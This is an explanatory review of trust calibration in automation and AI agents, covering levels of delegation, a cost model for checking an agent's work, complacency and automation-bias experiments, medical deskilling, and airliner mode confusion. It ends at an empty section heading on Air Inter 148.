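# Calibrating user trust in automated systems: graded delegation, predictability and the cost of unpredictable behaviour

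## Trust, reliance and levels of delegation

Trust calibration means matching people's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. Research on it dates from the 1970s and 1980s and grew out of the study of supervisory control, in which a person oversees a process run by a computer. The same problem now arises in everyday office work with AI agents, which are systems built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as web browsers or code editors. Anyone who gives an agent work must decide how much to delegate and how closely to check the results.

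*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent shares the user's computer, where it can open web pages, run code and write documents. Suppose it returns a long report with charts and references. The user might forward the report to a colleague unread, or check that every reference exists and supports the sentence that cites it. They might also have chosen from the start to do the analysis themselves and have the agent do the reading.

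### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an action

Trust is the user's expectation that a system will do what they want in a situation where it might not. Reliance is leaving a task to the system or acting on its output without checking it. In their review *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) found that earlier authors had used "trust" for both, and for several things in between. They distinguished them using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow.

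Circumstances can keep people from relying on a system they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system they don't fully trust. A user with a deadline in ten minutes might forward an agent's report while doubting half of it. Researchers therefore need separate measures, such as a questionnaire for trust and a count of how often people accept the system's output for reliance.

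Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two further properties, resolution and specificity, because a user's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in most situations. Resolution is how precisely trust tracks differences in reliability. If a system's reliability drops from 95% to 60% and the user's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Functional specificity is high when the user trusts the system's separate functions and modes to different degrees, and temporal specificity is high when trust changes from moment to moment as the situation makes the system more or less capable.

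Suppose an assistant gets 30% of grammar questions right, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about photographs. A user who expects 60% accuracy on all three is right about the average, but will trust the assistant too much on grammar and too little on photographs.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, ran an experiment with this assistant. They scripted its answers to match the three accuracy levels and gave 240 American adults ten trials of each task, in varying order. On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then stated how likely the AI was to be right next time. The experiment therefore measured both trust (or something close to it) and reliance on each trial.

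Participants' expectations carried over from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next about 3 points more optimistic, or about 4 in a simpler statistical model that didn't account for each person's general optimism. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict, because a system's performance on one task is usually some evidence of how it will perform on another. In this experiment it was bad evidence, but participants couldn't have known that in advance.

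Within a task, people learned in the right direction and too slowly. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how far a consistent person would move after each answer. They asked participants at the start what they would believe if the next answer turned out right, and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. From the replies they worked out how much weight each person put on their starting belief, expressed as a number *n* of imagined earlier trials. After the *t*-th real trial, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, moves the belief by

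(outcome − current belief) / (*n* + *t*),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 60% with a weight of four imagined trials should therefore rise by 0.4/5, or 8 percentage points, after one right answer. Participants moved about half as far as the formula prescribes (the estimate was 0.52 on the strictest treatment of the data). In Lee and See's terms, slow learning costs resolution and the leak between tasks costs functional specificity.

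Participants who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more trials to it, while those with more confidence in themselves delegated fewer, even when they held the same belief about the AI. Judging the AI was also easier than in ordinary use, because participants learned the correct answer after every trial. The person with the economics report may never find out which of its figures were wrong. However, few people use an assistant that does worse than chance on yes-or-no questions, as the scripted AI did on grammar, so the size of the leak may not carry over to real products.

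### Predictability, dependability and faith

The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed in 1985 that the basis of trust changes as two people get to know each other. In Lee and See's summary, trust rests early on predictability, the degree to which one can anticipate what the partner will do. It later rests on dependability, a judgement that the partner behaves consistently, and in a mature relationship on faith, a general conviction that one can count on the partner.

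Bonnie Muir adapted this to machines. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described trust as three expectations: that things will go on as they have, that the other party is technically competent, and that it will meet its responsibilities. Muir's 1994 model applies each of these at each of the three stages, giving nine expectations in all. For the economics report, a user who trusts the agent's competence at the predictability stage would expect its next summary to be as accurate as its previous ones. At the faith stage, the user would expect it to be able to handle a kind of analysis they have never seen it attempt.

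The order of the stages has not held up well. When Muir and Moray tested the model in 1996 on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, they found the stages in reverse order, with faith first and predictability last. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulated plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students, then tested the model in a simulator of a partly automated car, and then returned to the plant with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust from beginning to end. The samples were so small that neither sequence deserves much confidence. A plausible reason for Muir and Moray's result is that newcomers have seen too little of a machine's behaviour to predict it, so they have to base their initial trust on something other than evidence.

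The three bases of trust remain useful without the sequence, because different things would weaken each one. Lee and See adapt them for automation as performance (what the system does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it), and argue that trust with several bases is sturdier than trust with one. A user who knows only that an agent's last five reports were good has little other basis for trust when the sixth is bad. A user who also knows that the agent cannot read paywalled articles can see why the sixth went wrong and guess which future reports will have the same problem.

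Mismatched trust leads to two kinds of behaviour, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse and disuse. Misuse, or overreliance, is relying on automation where it is likely to fail, usually because the person has unknowingly gone outside the conditions it needs. Disuse, or underreliance, is rejecting automation that would have done the job. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

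Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, credit Muir (1987) with the idea of calibrated trust as an exact match between trust and a system's capabilities, and they treat the absence of misuse and disuse as evidence of that match. This conflates trust with reliance. The user with the ten-minute deadline may judge the agent's reliability perfectly and still rely on it too much. Calling reliance excessive also requires knowing how much would have been right, which depends on the task as well as the system's reliability. For example, an agent that gets nine answers in ten right is reliable enough to pick a restaurant but not nearly enough to file a tax return.

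### When a check is worth its cost

The missing ingredient is cost. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, *L* the loss if nobody catches the error, and *c* the cost of a check. Assume for now that a check catches every error. Leaving the work unchecked then costs *pL* on average, and checking it costs *c*. The user should leave it unchecked only if

*pL* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c*/*L*.

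The break-even reliability is therefore 1 − *c*/*L*. If a check costs $5 and an uncaught error costs $200, then *c*/*L* is 2.5% and the break-even reliability is 97.5%.

Suppose a user gives an agent 100 tasks and it gets 10 wrong. Suppose also that some signal, perhaps the agent's stated confidence, flags 20 of the tasks, and 9 of the 10 errors are among them.

| What the user checks | Cost of checks | Errors missed | Cost of errors | Total |
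|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Everything | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 20 tasks at random (on average) | 100 | 8 | 1,600 | 1,700 |
| The 20 flagged tasks | 100 | 1 | 200 | 300 |

At 90% reliability the agent is well short of break-even, so a user who cannot tell its good work from its bad should check all of it. With the flag, the user needs to check only the 20 flagged tasks, where the error rate is 45% (9 in 20). Among the other 80, the error rate is 1.25% (1 in 80), which is below the break-even rate of 2.5%, so the user can safely leave them unchecked.

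A flag has to be fairly accurate to achieve this. If the 20 flagged tasks had contained 8 of the errors, the total would have been 500, the same as for checking everything, because 2 errors in the remaining 80 tasks is exactly the break-even rate of 2.5%. If they had contained 7, checking only the flagged tasks would have brought the total to 700, and the user would have done better to ignore the flag and check everything.

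Raising the agent's reliability from 90% to 95% halves its errors, but without a flag the user still does best to check everything, so the cost stays at 500. The agent would have to reach 98.5% to bring the cost down to 300 through accuracy alone. An agent of a given accuracy is more useful when the user can predict where it will fail. In this example, that predictability at 90% reliability helps the user as much as removing 85% of the errors.

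The user does not know *p* and relies on trust instead, so miscalibration is costly. A user who mistakes the 90% agent for a 99% agent checks nothing, at a cost of 2,000 instead of 500. The opposite mistake leads the user to check everything, at a cost of 500 instead of 200. With these figures overreliance is the more costly mistake, but a high enough cost of checking would reverse that.

Two of the assumptions, that checks catch every error and that every error costs the same, matter a good deal in practice. If a check catches only half the errors, it is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds 5%, and checking all 100 tasks costs 1,500, including the uncaught errors. If an error costs 20 instead of 200, the break-even reliability drops to 75% and the 90% agent needs no checking. A user whose trust in an agent stays the same should therefore check its work on some tasks and rely on it unchecked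 on others. When a loss cannot be reversed, minimising the average loss may be the wrong goal.

*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes a similar design. It sorts requests into 30 types and uses records from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. When a new request arrives, the system shows the user which type it seems to be, lets the user correct this, and chooses the model with the best record on that type. If the type's tie rate exceeds a threshold, the system adds a safeguard, such as a clarifying question or an audit by a second model.

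The threshold plays the same role as *c*/*L* in the checking rule, but Gu assumes it rather than deriving it from costs. The signal is also a rough proxy for error, since two answers can tie because both are good. Gu calls the tie rate a cue to disagreement and ambiguity and does not claim that it measures difficulty. The evidence so far is that the request types help predict which model people will prefer and how hard a prompt is. Gu did not run an experiment with users to test whether seeing such cues helps them catch more errors.

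### Ladders of delegation

The checking rule treats reliance as a yes-or-no choice about finished work. Lee and See make the same simplification, but acknowledge that automation can combine many modes and that reliance on it is often a matter of degree. A level of delegation says how much a system may decide and do before a person must approve. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of such levels back to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE are a scale of the same kind.

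The best-known wording of the ten levels comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At level 1 the person decides and does everything unaided. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it judges a report necessary. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

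The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale, though it looks small. If the user isn't paying attention, a level 5 system waits for approval and the work is only delayed, whereas a level 6 system takes the user's silence as consent and goes ahead with work nobody has checked.

Feng and colleagues define the five levels of their scale for AI agents by the user's role, and they apply each level to the economics request. As an *operator*, the user plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. As a *collaborator*, the user edits a plan drafted by the agent, and the two then divide the work. In the example, the agent reads and summarises while the user handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. The user sees everything the agent does and can take over any part of it, for instance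 if the agent starts citing papers that do not exist.

When the user is a *consultant*, the agent leads. It asks which parts of the literature deserve more attention, and the user can pause it or request changes but may be unable to take over the work directly. When the user is an *approver*, the agent shows its plan without inviting comment and returns only when it is stuck or an action needs approval. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval, such as anything behind a login screen. When the user is an *observer*, the agent produces the report alone, and the user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

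The word "consultant" means different things in different scales of delegation. Level 2 of the scale from Morris and colleagues is "AI as a consultant", an AI that contributes something substantial but only when a person calls on it. In the scale from Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the human and the agent is in charge. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such taxonomies, lists both scales. It also places a risk of over-reliance at level 1, which suggests that over-reliance can begin before a system acts alone. For example, an operator who pastes an unread summary into a document relies on the agent completely for that paragraph.

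Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capabilities. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a modest one run unattended on narrow, simple work. This fits the checking rule, which depends on how serious errors are as well as how often they occur. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. A program that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while the reverse is true of an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for feedback.

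Their proposal for measuring the level is harder to reconcile with this claim. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human help and, if it misses a pass mark, repeats the tasks with increasing user involvement until it passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because it cannot do the work or because its designers made it stop and ask. The procedure gives both agents the same level, although a user has reason to check the first agent's work closely and may not need to do so for the second.

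### Who changes the level

A fixed level of delegation will often be wrong, because a user's trust changes with experience and tasks differ in what is at stake. Human-factors researchers call a system adaptable if the user changes the level and adaptive if the machine does. An approver who lists in advance the actions that need a signature is using an adaptable system. So is a programmer who switches between a coding agent's permission modes, which determine which actions need approval. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) cites an adaptive design by Milliken and Milliken in which a robot estimates its user's expertise and sets its own degree of autonomy accordingly.

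Both adaptable and adaptive systems have drawbacks. Adjusting an adaptable system takes attention, which the user may have least of when an adjustment would help most. An adaptive system spares the user that effort, but the user has to keep track of its changing behaviour, since it may not ask for approval today where it did yesterday. Its estimate of the user can also be wrong, and a user who cannot see the estimate cannot correct it. Gu's proposal falls between the two, since the system decides when to add a safeguard but shows its reasons and lets the user override its interpretation of the request. That seems the better default when there is time for it.

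### One ladder or four

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens objected in 2000 that a single ladder of automation levels hides which part of the work the person has delegated. They divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another. In the economics case, an agent might search for sources by itself, analyse the data together with the user, leave the conclusions to the user, and format the document by itself. No single number describes that arrangement, and two agents with the same number could differ in every function the user cares about.

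Their own remedy was to keep the ladder and apply it separately to each of four functions, which gives each system a profile of levels. A single scale can also be defended on the grounds that it serves a different purpose. The scale from Feng and colleagues grades the user's involvement, and a person about to start an agent most needs to know whether it will stop and ask. A short scale also suits regulation and industry practice better than a profile would, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the driving levels as proof that such a scale can anchor both.

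The reply is partly fair. A single level is a reasonable label for an agent but a poor guide to checking its work, because some functions take much more work to check than others. The user can catch a false reference in the economics report in a minute. A relevant study that the agent never found won't appear in the report, so the user can catch the omission only by repeating the search. If that costs 100, compared with 5 for checking the reference, and the loss is still 200, then under the checking rule the user should repeat the search only if it goes wrong more than half the time. If the search goes unchecked, an approver who reads every line of the report is still approving conclusions drawn from evidence that the agent selected.

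## Laboratory experiments on complacency

Under the checking rule, a user checks a system's work whenever doing so is worth the effort. People who supervise automation for hours do not make this calculation, and most have other tasks to do at the same time. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant. The term comes from aviation, where the coding manual for NASA's incident reports defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in order. Investigators can apply that label after an accident, but they cannot use it to estimate how many failures a complacent pilot would miss.

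### Steady and varying reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured complacency in two experiments with 40 people. Participants flew a simple simulation on a personal computer, with three tasks on the screen at once. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of one window, and ran pumps in another to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. The third task was to watch four gauges for out-of-range readings, but the computer did most of this monitoring.

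*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments, which tested 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. When the computer caught one, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key. Participants knew that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. The experimenters also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

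The computer's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. All participants completed twelve blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters turned the automation off in the last two blocks to simulate a total breakdown.

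The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they differed clearly after about 20. People whose computer varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose computer was consistently reliable caught only about a third over the whole experiment. This second group improved after the automation broke down completely, but never reached the first group's level.

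The results count against the idea that the steady group did worse because it had fewer failures to keep it alert. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose computer missed two, although these subgroups were small and a modest difference between them could have escaped notice. The varying group, whose computer missed an average of four and a half, did better than both. It did not neglect its other work, since its tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse.

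Attentive monitoring made up for almost the whole difference between 56% and 87.5% reliability. The better steady computer missed two of the 16 faults, so a person who caught a third of its misses would bring the total detected to about 14.7. The worse computer missed seven, so a person who caught 80% of them would bring the total to 14.6.

Parasuraman and colleagues used the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment* to explain why consistent performance by the automation weakened monitoring. People form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and they stop revising that view if they keep encountering it in the same conditions. Routine, repetition and extremes of workload encourage this. A participant whose computer performed the same way in every block could decide early how much watching it needed and never have cause to reconsider, while one whose computer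 alternated between good and poor performance every ten minutes could not settle on an answer. The detection rates fit this account, though they are not direct evidence of what participants were thinking.

In the 1993 experiments, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether reliability was steady or varied. Complacency of this kind therefore depends on having something else to do. This seriously limits any scheme that relies on human oversight, because people usually delegate work so that they can do something else.

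The result also complicates the case for predictable automation, since the group with the less predictable computer monitored it better. But that group had to watch the gauges constantly, because nothing told them how reliable the computer was in any given ten minutes. A driver or an office worker who has to do that has gained little from delegating. Designers can instead keep the automation as good as possible and return the task to the user now and then. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as well established that returning control intermittently can prevent complacency.

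In a separate experiment in 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues had the computer take over one of three tasks for ten minutes and then give it back, four times. They found no lasting drop in performance when people resumed manual control. With only six people in each group and such short spells of automation, the result is encouraging at most.

### How often a person should look

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with three tasks cannot watch the gauges constantly, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. To call that person complacent, a researcher must know how often they looked and how often they should have looked. The right frequency depends on how often the system fails and how serious a missed failure is. On this view, people are complacent if they look less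 often than they should, and sceptical if they look more often, which wastes effort.

In the 1993 task, a fault stayed on the screen for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults, and someone who glanced every 12 or 13 seconds would catch about 80%. Those figures roughly match the two groups' results, but detection rates alone don't show which habit is right. If the tracking task mattered a great deal and a missed gauge fault mattered very little, glancing every 30 seconds might be the better policy.

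The experiment is still informative despite this objection. By any standard based on how often failures occur, people facing seven misses per block should have looked more often than people facing an average of four and a half, but they apparently looked less often. Either they were complacent or the varying group was too sceptical, and in both cases people did not match their attention to the failure rate.

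Parasuraman and Manzey replied to this criticism in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by tying complacency to attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention away from the automated one, and researchers can observe that shift directly instead of inferring it from a missed failure. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had done so in 2008 with a simulated process plant in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. They compared the readings that participants opened before accepting a diagnosis with the readings needed to verify it. The needed readings supply the missing standard for how much checking is enough, at least where full verification is plainly required. This method works less well for continuous monitoring, where the right amount of checking depends on how much weight someone gives to missed failures and to time taken from other tasks.

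### Omission and commission

In the gauge experiment, the computer either dealt with a fault or failed to notice it. Many systems also recommend actions, so a person can follow bad advice as well as miss what the system missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both mistakes, which they called *automation bias*, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). An *error of omission* is failing to respond to an event because the aid did not flag it. An *error of commission* is following the aid's recommendation even though other information shows that it is wrong.

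According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half with an automated aid and half with the flight instruments alone. Both groups could see the instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, people using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the group without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, people followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases.

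Those rates describe the moments when the aid was wrong. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares identical events with and without an aid and reports that people did modestly better with it on the other events. The aid's value therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose it adds 2 percentage points to a person's success rate when it works and subtracts 38 when it fails to signal an event. The aid raises the overall success rate only if it fails on fewer than 5% of events (2 / (2 + 38)), and the limit is lower still if missing an event is especially harmful.

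In the same comparison, people with an aid missed events that people without one caught on the same task, so the aid itself, rather than simple carelessness, produced the omissions. A plausible mechanism is that people begin to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the aid flags nearly every event, they are usually right, but once they stop scanning the instruments, they have no way to notice the events it misses.

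In an experiment with two-person crews and people working alone, Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it, which is too strong as a general statement given the reduction in commission errors. A plausible explanation for the difference is that a recommendation gives the trained person a definite moment to check the instruments, whereas a missing alert does not. Crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error, which suggests that adding a second person who watches the same aid is a weak safeguard.

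Medical studies have found similar results with qualified staff. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

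Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from a language model. One group received sound recommendations throughout, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second, so general training in AI did not stop the errors from lowering doctors' scores. The trial had no group working without a language model, so it is unclear whether the second group would have done better unaided. Written cases also lack much of what a doctor would learn from seeing a patient in person, and an error rate of one in two is far higher than most people would tolerate from a tool they used every day.

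### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies of automated aids that diagnose or give alerts. People performed better with more reliable aids, and did equally well with and without an aid when its reliability was about 70%. Below that, they did worse than people who had no aid, even though they could in principle have ignored it.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* places the reliability threshold at around 75% and describes behaviour on both sides of it. People using an aid more reliable than they are do better than they would alone, but worse than if they accepted everything it told them. As the aid's reliability falls, they depend on it less, but they may still depend on it after it has become a hindrance. They adjust in the right direction but not far enough, much as participants did when they learned the scripted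 assistant's accuracy in the study by Biswas and colleagues.

Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability mattered more when workload was high. People under pressure use a poor aid because it frees attention for their other tasks, which may be reasonable. An aid that makes gauge monitoring slightly worse but improves performance on all the other tasks could still be worth keeping, and comparing performance on the aided task alone would not show the improvement.

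The 70% figure is an average over particular tasks and should not serve as a general pass mark. The threshold depends on how well the person would do without the aid and on the kinds of error the aid makes. A false alarm wastes time, while a miss leaves a fault undetected, and two aids with the same overall reliability can produce different proportions of each. How much people depend on an aid also varies with how easily they notice its errors.

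### More automation, and harder failures

Automated systems differ in their level of delegation as well as their reliability. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within one function, or if it took over a later function such as choosing an action. They ranked the conditions within each experiment and used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how closely the degree of automation tracked each outcome. Tau is +1 if the outcome rises with every step up in automation, −1 if it falls with every step, and 0 if there is no trend.

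| Outcome as automation increased | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on taking over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows matter most because they show that more automation helped while it worked and hurt when it stopped working. The evidence on workload and situation awareness is much less consistent. Six of the 12 workload studies found a strong reduction and two found a strong increase. On situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing, five studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

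The most useful finding for a designer comes from the six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. The correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues infer that people who still choose the actions keep the understanding they need to take over. They recommend leaving people some part in decisions and actions wherever a takeover could be critical. The inference is reasonable, but the correlation is weakly supported, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown and both came from Manzey's own group.

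The method also recorded whether each difference was statistically significant but ignored its size, so a tiny effect and a huge one could count equally. In all but a few of the experiments, the participants were novices, mostly students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that can't be deduced from simple tasks, so researchers should study the workplaces themselves and build principles from there. Operators in a nuclear control room do have procedures, colleagues and years of training that a student at a simulator lacks. Still, this argument gives reason to doubt the size of the trade-off in such workplaces, but no reason to expect it to disappear.

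### Skill without practice

The experiments lasted minutes or hours. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described what might happen over years. Designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks are mostly monitoring, which people do badly when little happens, and taking over in an emergency, which requires skill that the operator used to maintain by running the process every day.

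An operator who takes over a malfunctioning plant also needs more skill than one who runs a healthy plant, because the automation handles the easy cases. New operators are in a worse position, as they may never have run the process by hand. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the largest investment in operator training. A highly reliable system can thus make people both less likely to notice a failure and less able to deal with it.

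Direct evidence of skill loss is hard to get because it requires measuring the same people's unaided performance before and after they have used automation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) came close to doing this. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

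Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patient's age and sex.

This was an observational study with no comparison group that worked without AI throughout, so another change during the same period could explain the drop. Patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from earlier patients in ways the adjustment missed, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also included only 19 doctors, all experienced, so it doesn't show what happens to trainees who learn with the system from the start.

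Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Doctors who had become used to marks on the screen may instead have searched less actively when there were none, which would be closer to complacency than to the decay Bainbridge described. A lapse in searching might recover after a few unaided examinations, while a lost skill would need retraining. Researchers could separate the two by showing the same doctors recorded examinations and tracking where they look as well as what they find.

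## Airliner autopilots and mode confusion

In the laboratory experiments, the automation missed a fault or gave bad advice. An airliner's autopilot can also surprise its crew while working as its designers intended. It has many modes, each with different rules for controlling the aircraft. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about which mode is active and so mispredicts what the aircraft will do next. The permission modes of coding agents can cause the same problem, but aviation researchers have simulator studies and detailed accident reports to work from.

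### How an autoflight system works

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can fly the aircraft along most of its route. Pilots can use a keyboard unit to enter a whole flight path, which the system then follows from point to point. They can also set a single target, such as a heading, altitude or vertical speed, on a separate panel and press a button for the mode that will achieve it. Abbreviations on one of the main displays show which modes are active.

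This gives pilots several levels of delegation. Pilots can change altitude in at least five ways, for example, which differ in how much they specify and how much the computer works out.

The system can also change modes without a command from the pilot. It does this when the aircraft reaches a target, such as the altitude at which it stops climbing and levels off, or to keep the aircraft within safe limits. In vertical speed mode, for example, the autopilot holds the rate of climb or descent that the pilot has set. If that rate is so high that it takes the airspeed outside its target range, the system switches to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb or descent may change sharply.

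A pilot can also change the mode by accident, because the effect of a control depends on what the aircraft is doing. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. Selecting a lower altitude normally only sets a new target. But if the aircraft is already levelling off near its previous target, the same action starts an "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The pilot apparently did not know that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. The crew discovered the active mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

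### What pilots failed to predict

Sarter and Woods studied 737-300 pilots in three ways, the first of which was a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that the system still had modes and features they didn't understand. When asked to describe surprises, pilots gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded, most often the switch out of vertical speed mode. Because only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had met problems may have been more likely to reply, the percentages are less informative than the descriptions.

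Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered the standard procedures, but late in training they still had trouble keeping track of mode changes they had not commanded.

The third study tested 20 pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the second pilot while an observer recorded what they did and asked questions during quiet periods.

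| Task or question | Pilots who answered fully, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Which two autothrottle indications appear during take-off | 5 |
| At what height the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the approach mode | 3 |
| What happens if the climb in vertical speed mode is too steep | 9 |

The aborted take-off shows why such gaps matter. During take-off, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers forward to full take-off power, and until the aircraft reaches 64 knots it moves them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. To stop at 40 knots, a pilot must therefore disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left this step out, though three of them remembered it when the observer asked. One of the four who included it did not know what it was for.

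The experimenters also cut off the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking directly at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to alert pilots to a problem.

Most of the answers in the table describe what a pilot would do or expect. In a real aborted take-off, a pilot with a hand on the levers would feel them move and might hold them back, as two participants said they would. Six of the 20 participants had never flown the aircraft on a scheduled flight. The study is therefore better evidence of what pilots understood than of how often they would have crashed.

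An *automation surprise* occurs when the system does something its user did not expect. Sarter and Woods trace these surprises to gaps in pilots' mental model of the system and to displays that give weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. The two causes reinforce each other. Better feedback would let pilots discover the gaps during ordinary flying. Without it, they can rely on a few familiar methods for years and never meet a situation that would expose a mistake. One participant remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." These pilots had plenty of experience of the system's reliability with which to calibrate their trust, but almost all of it came from situations they understood.

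### Air Inter 148

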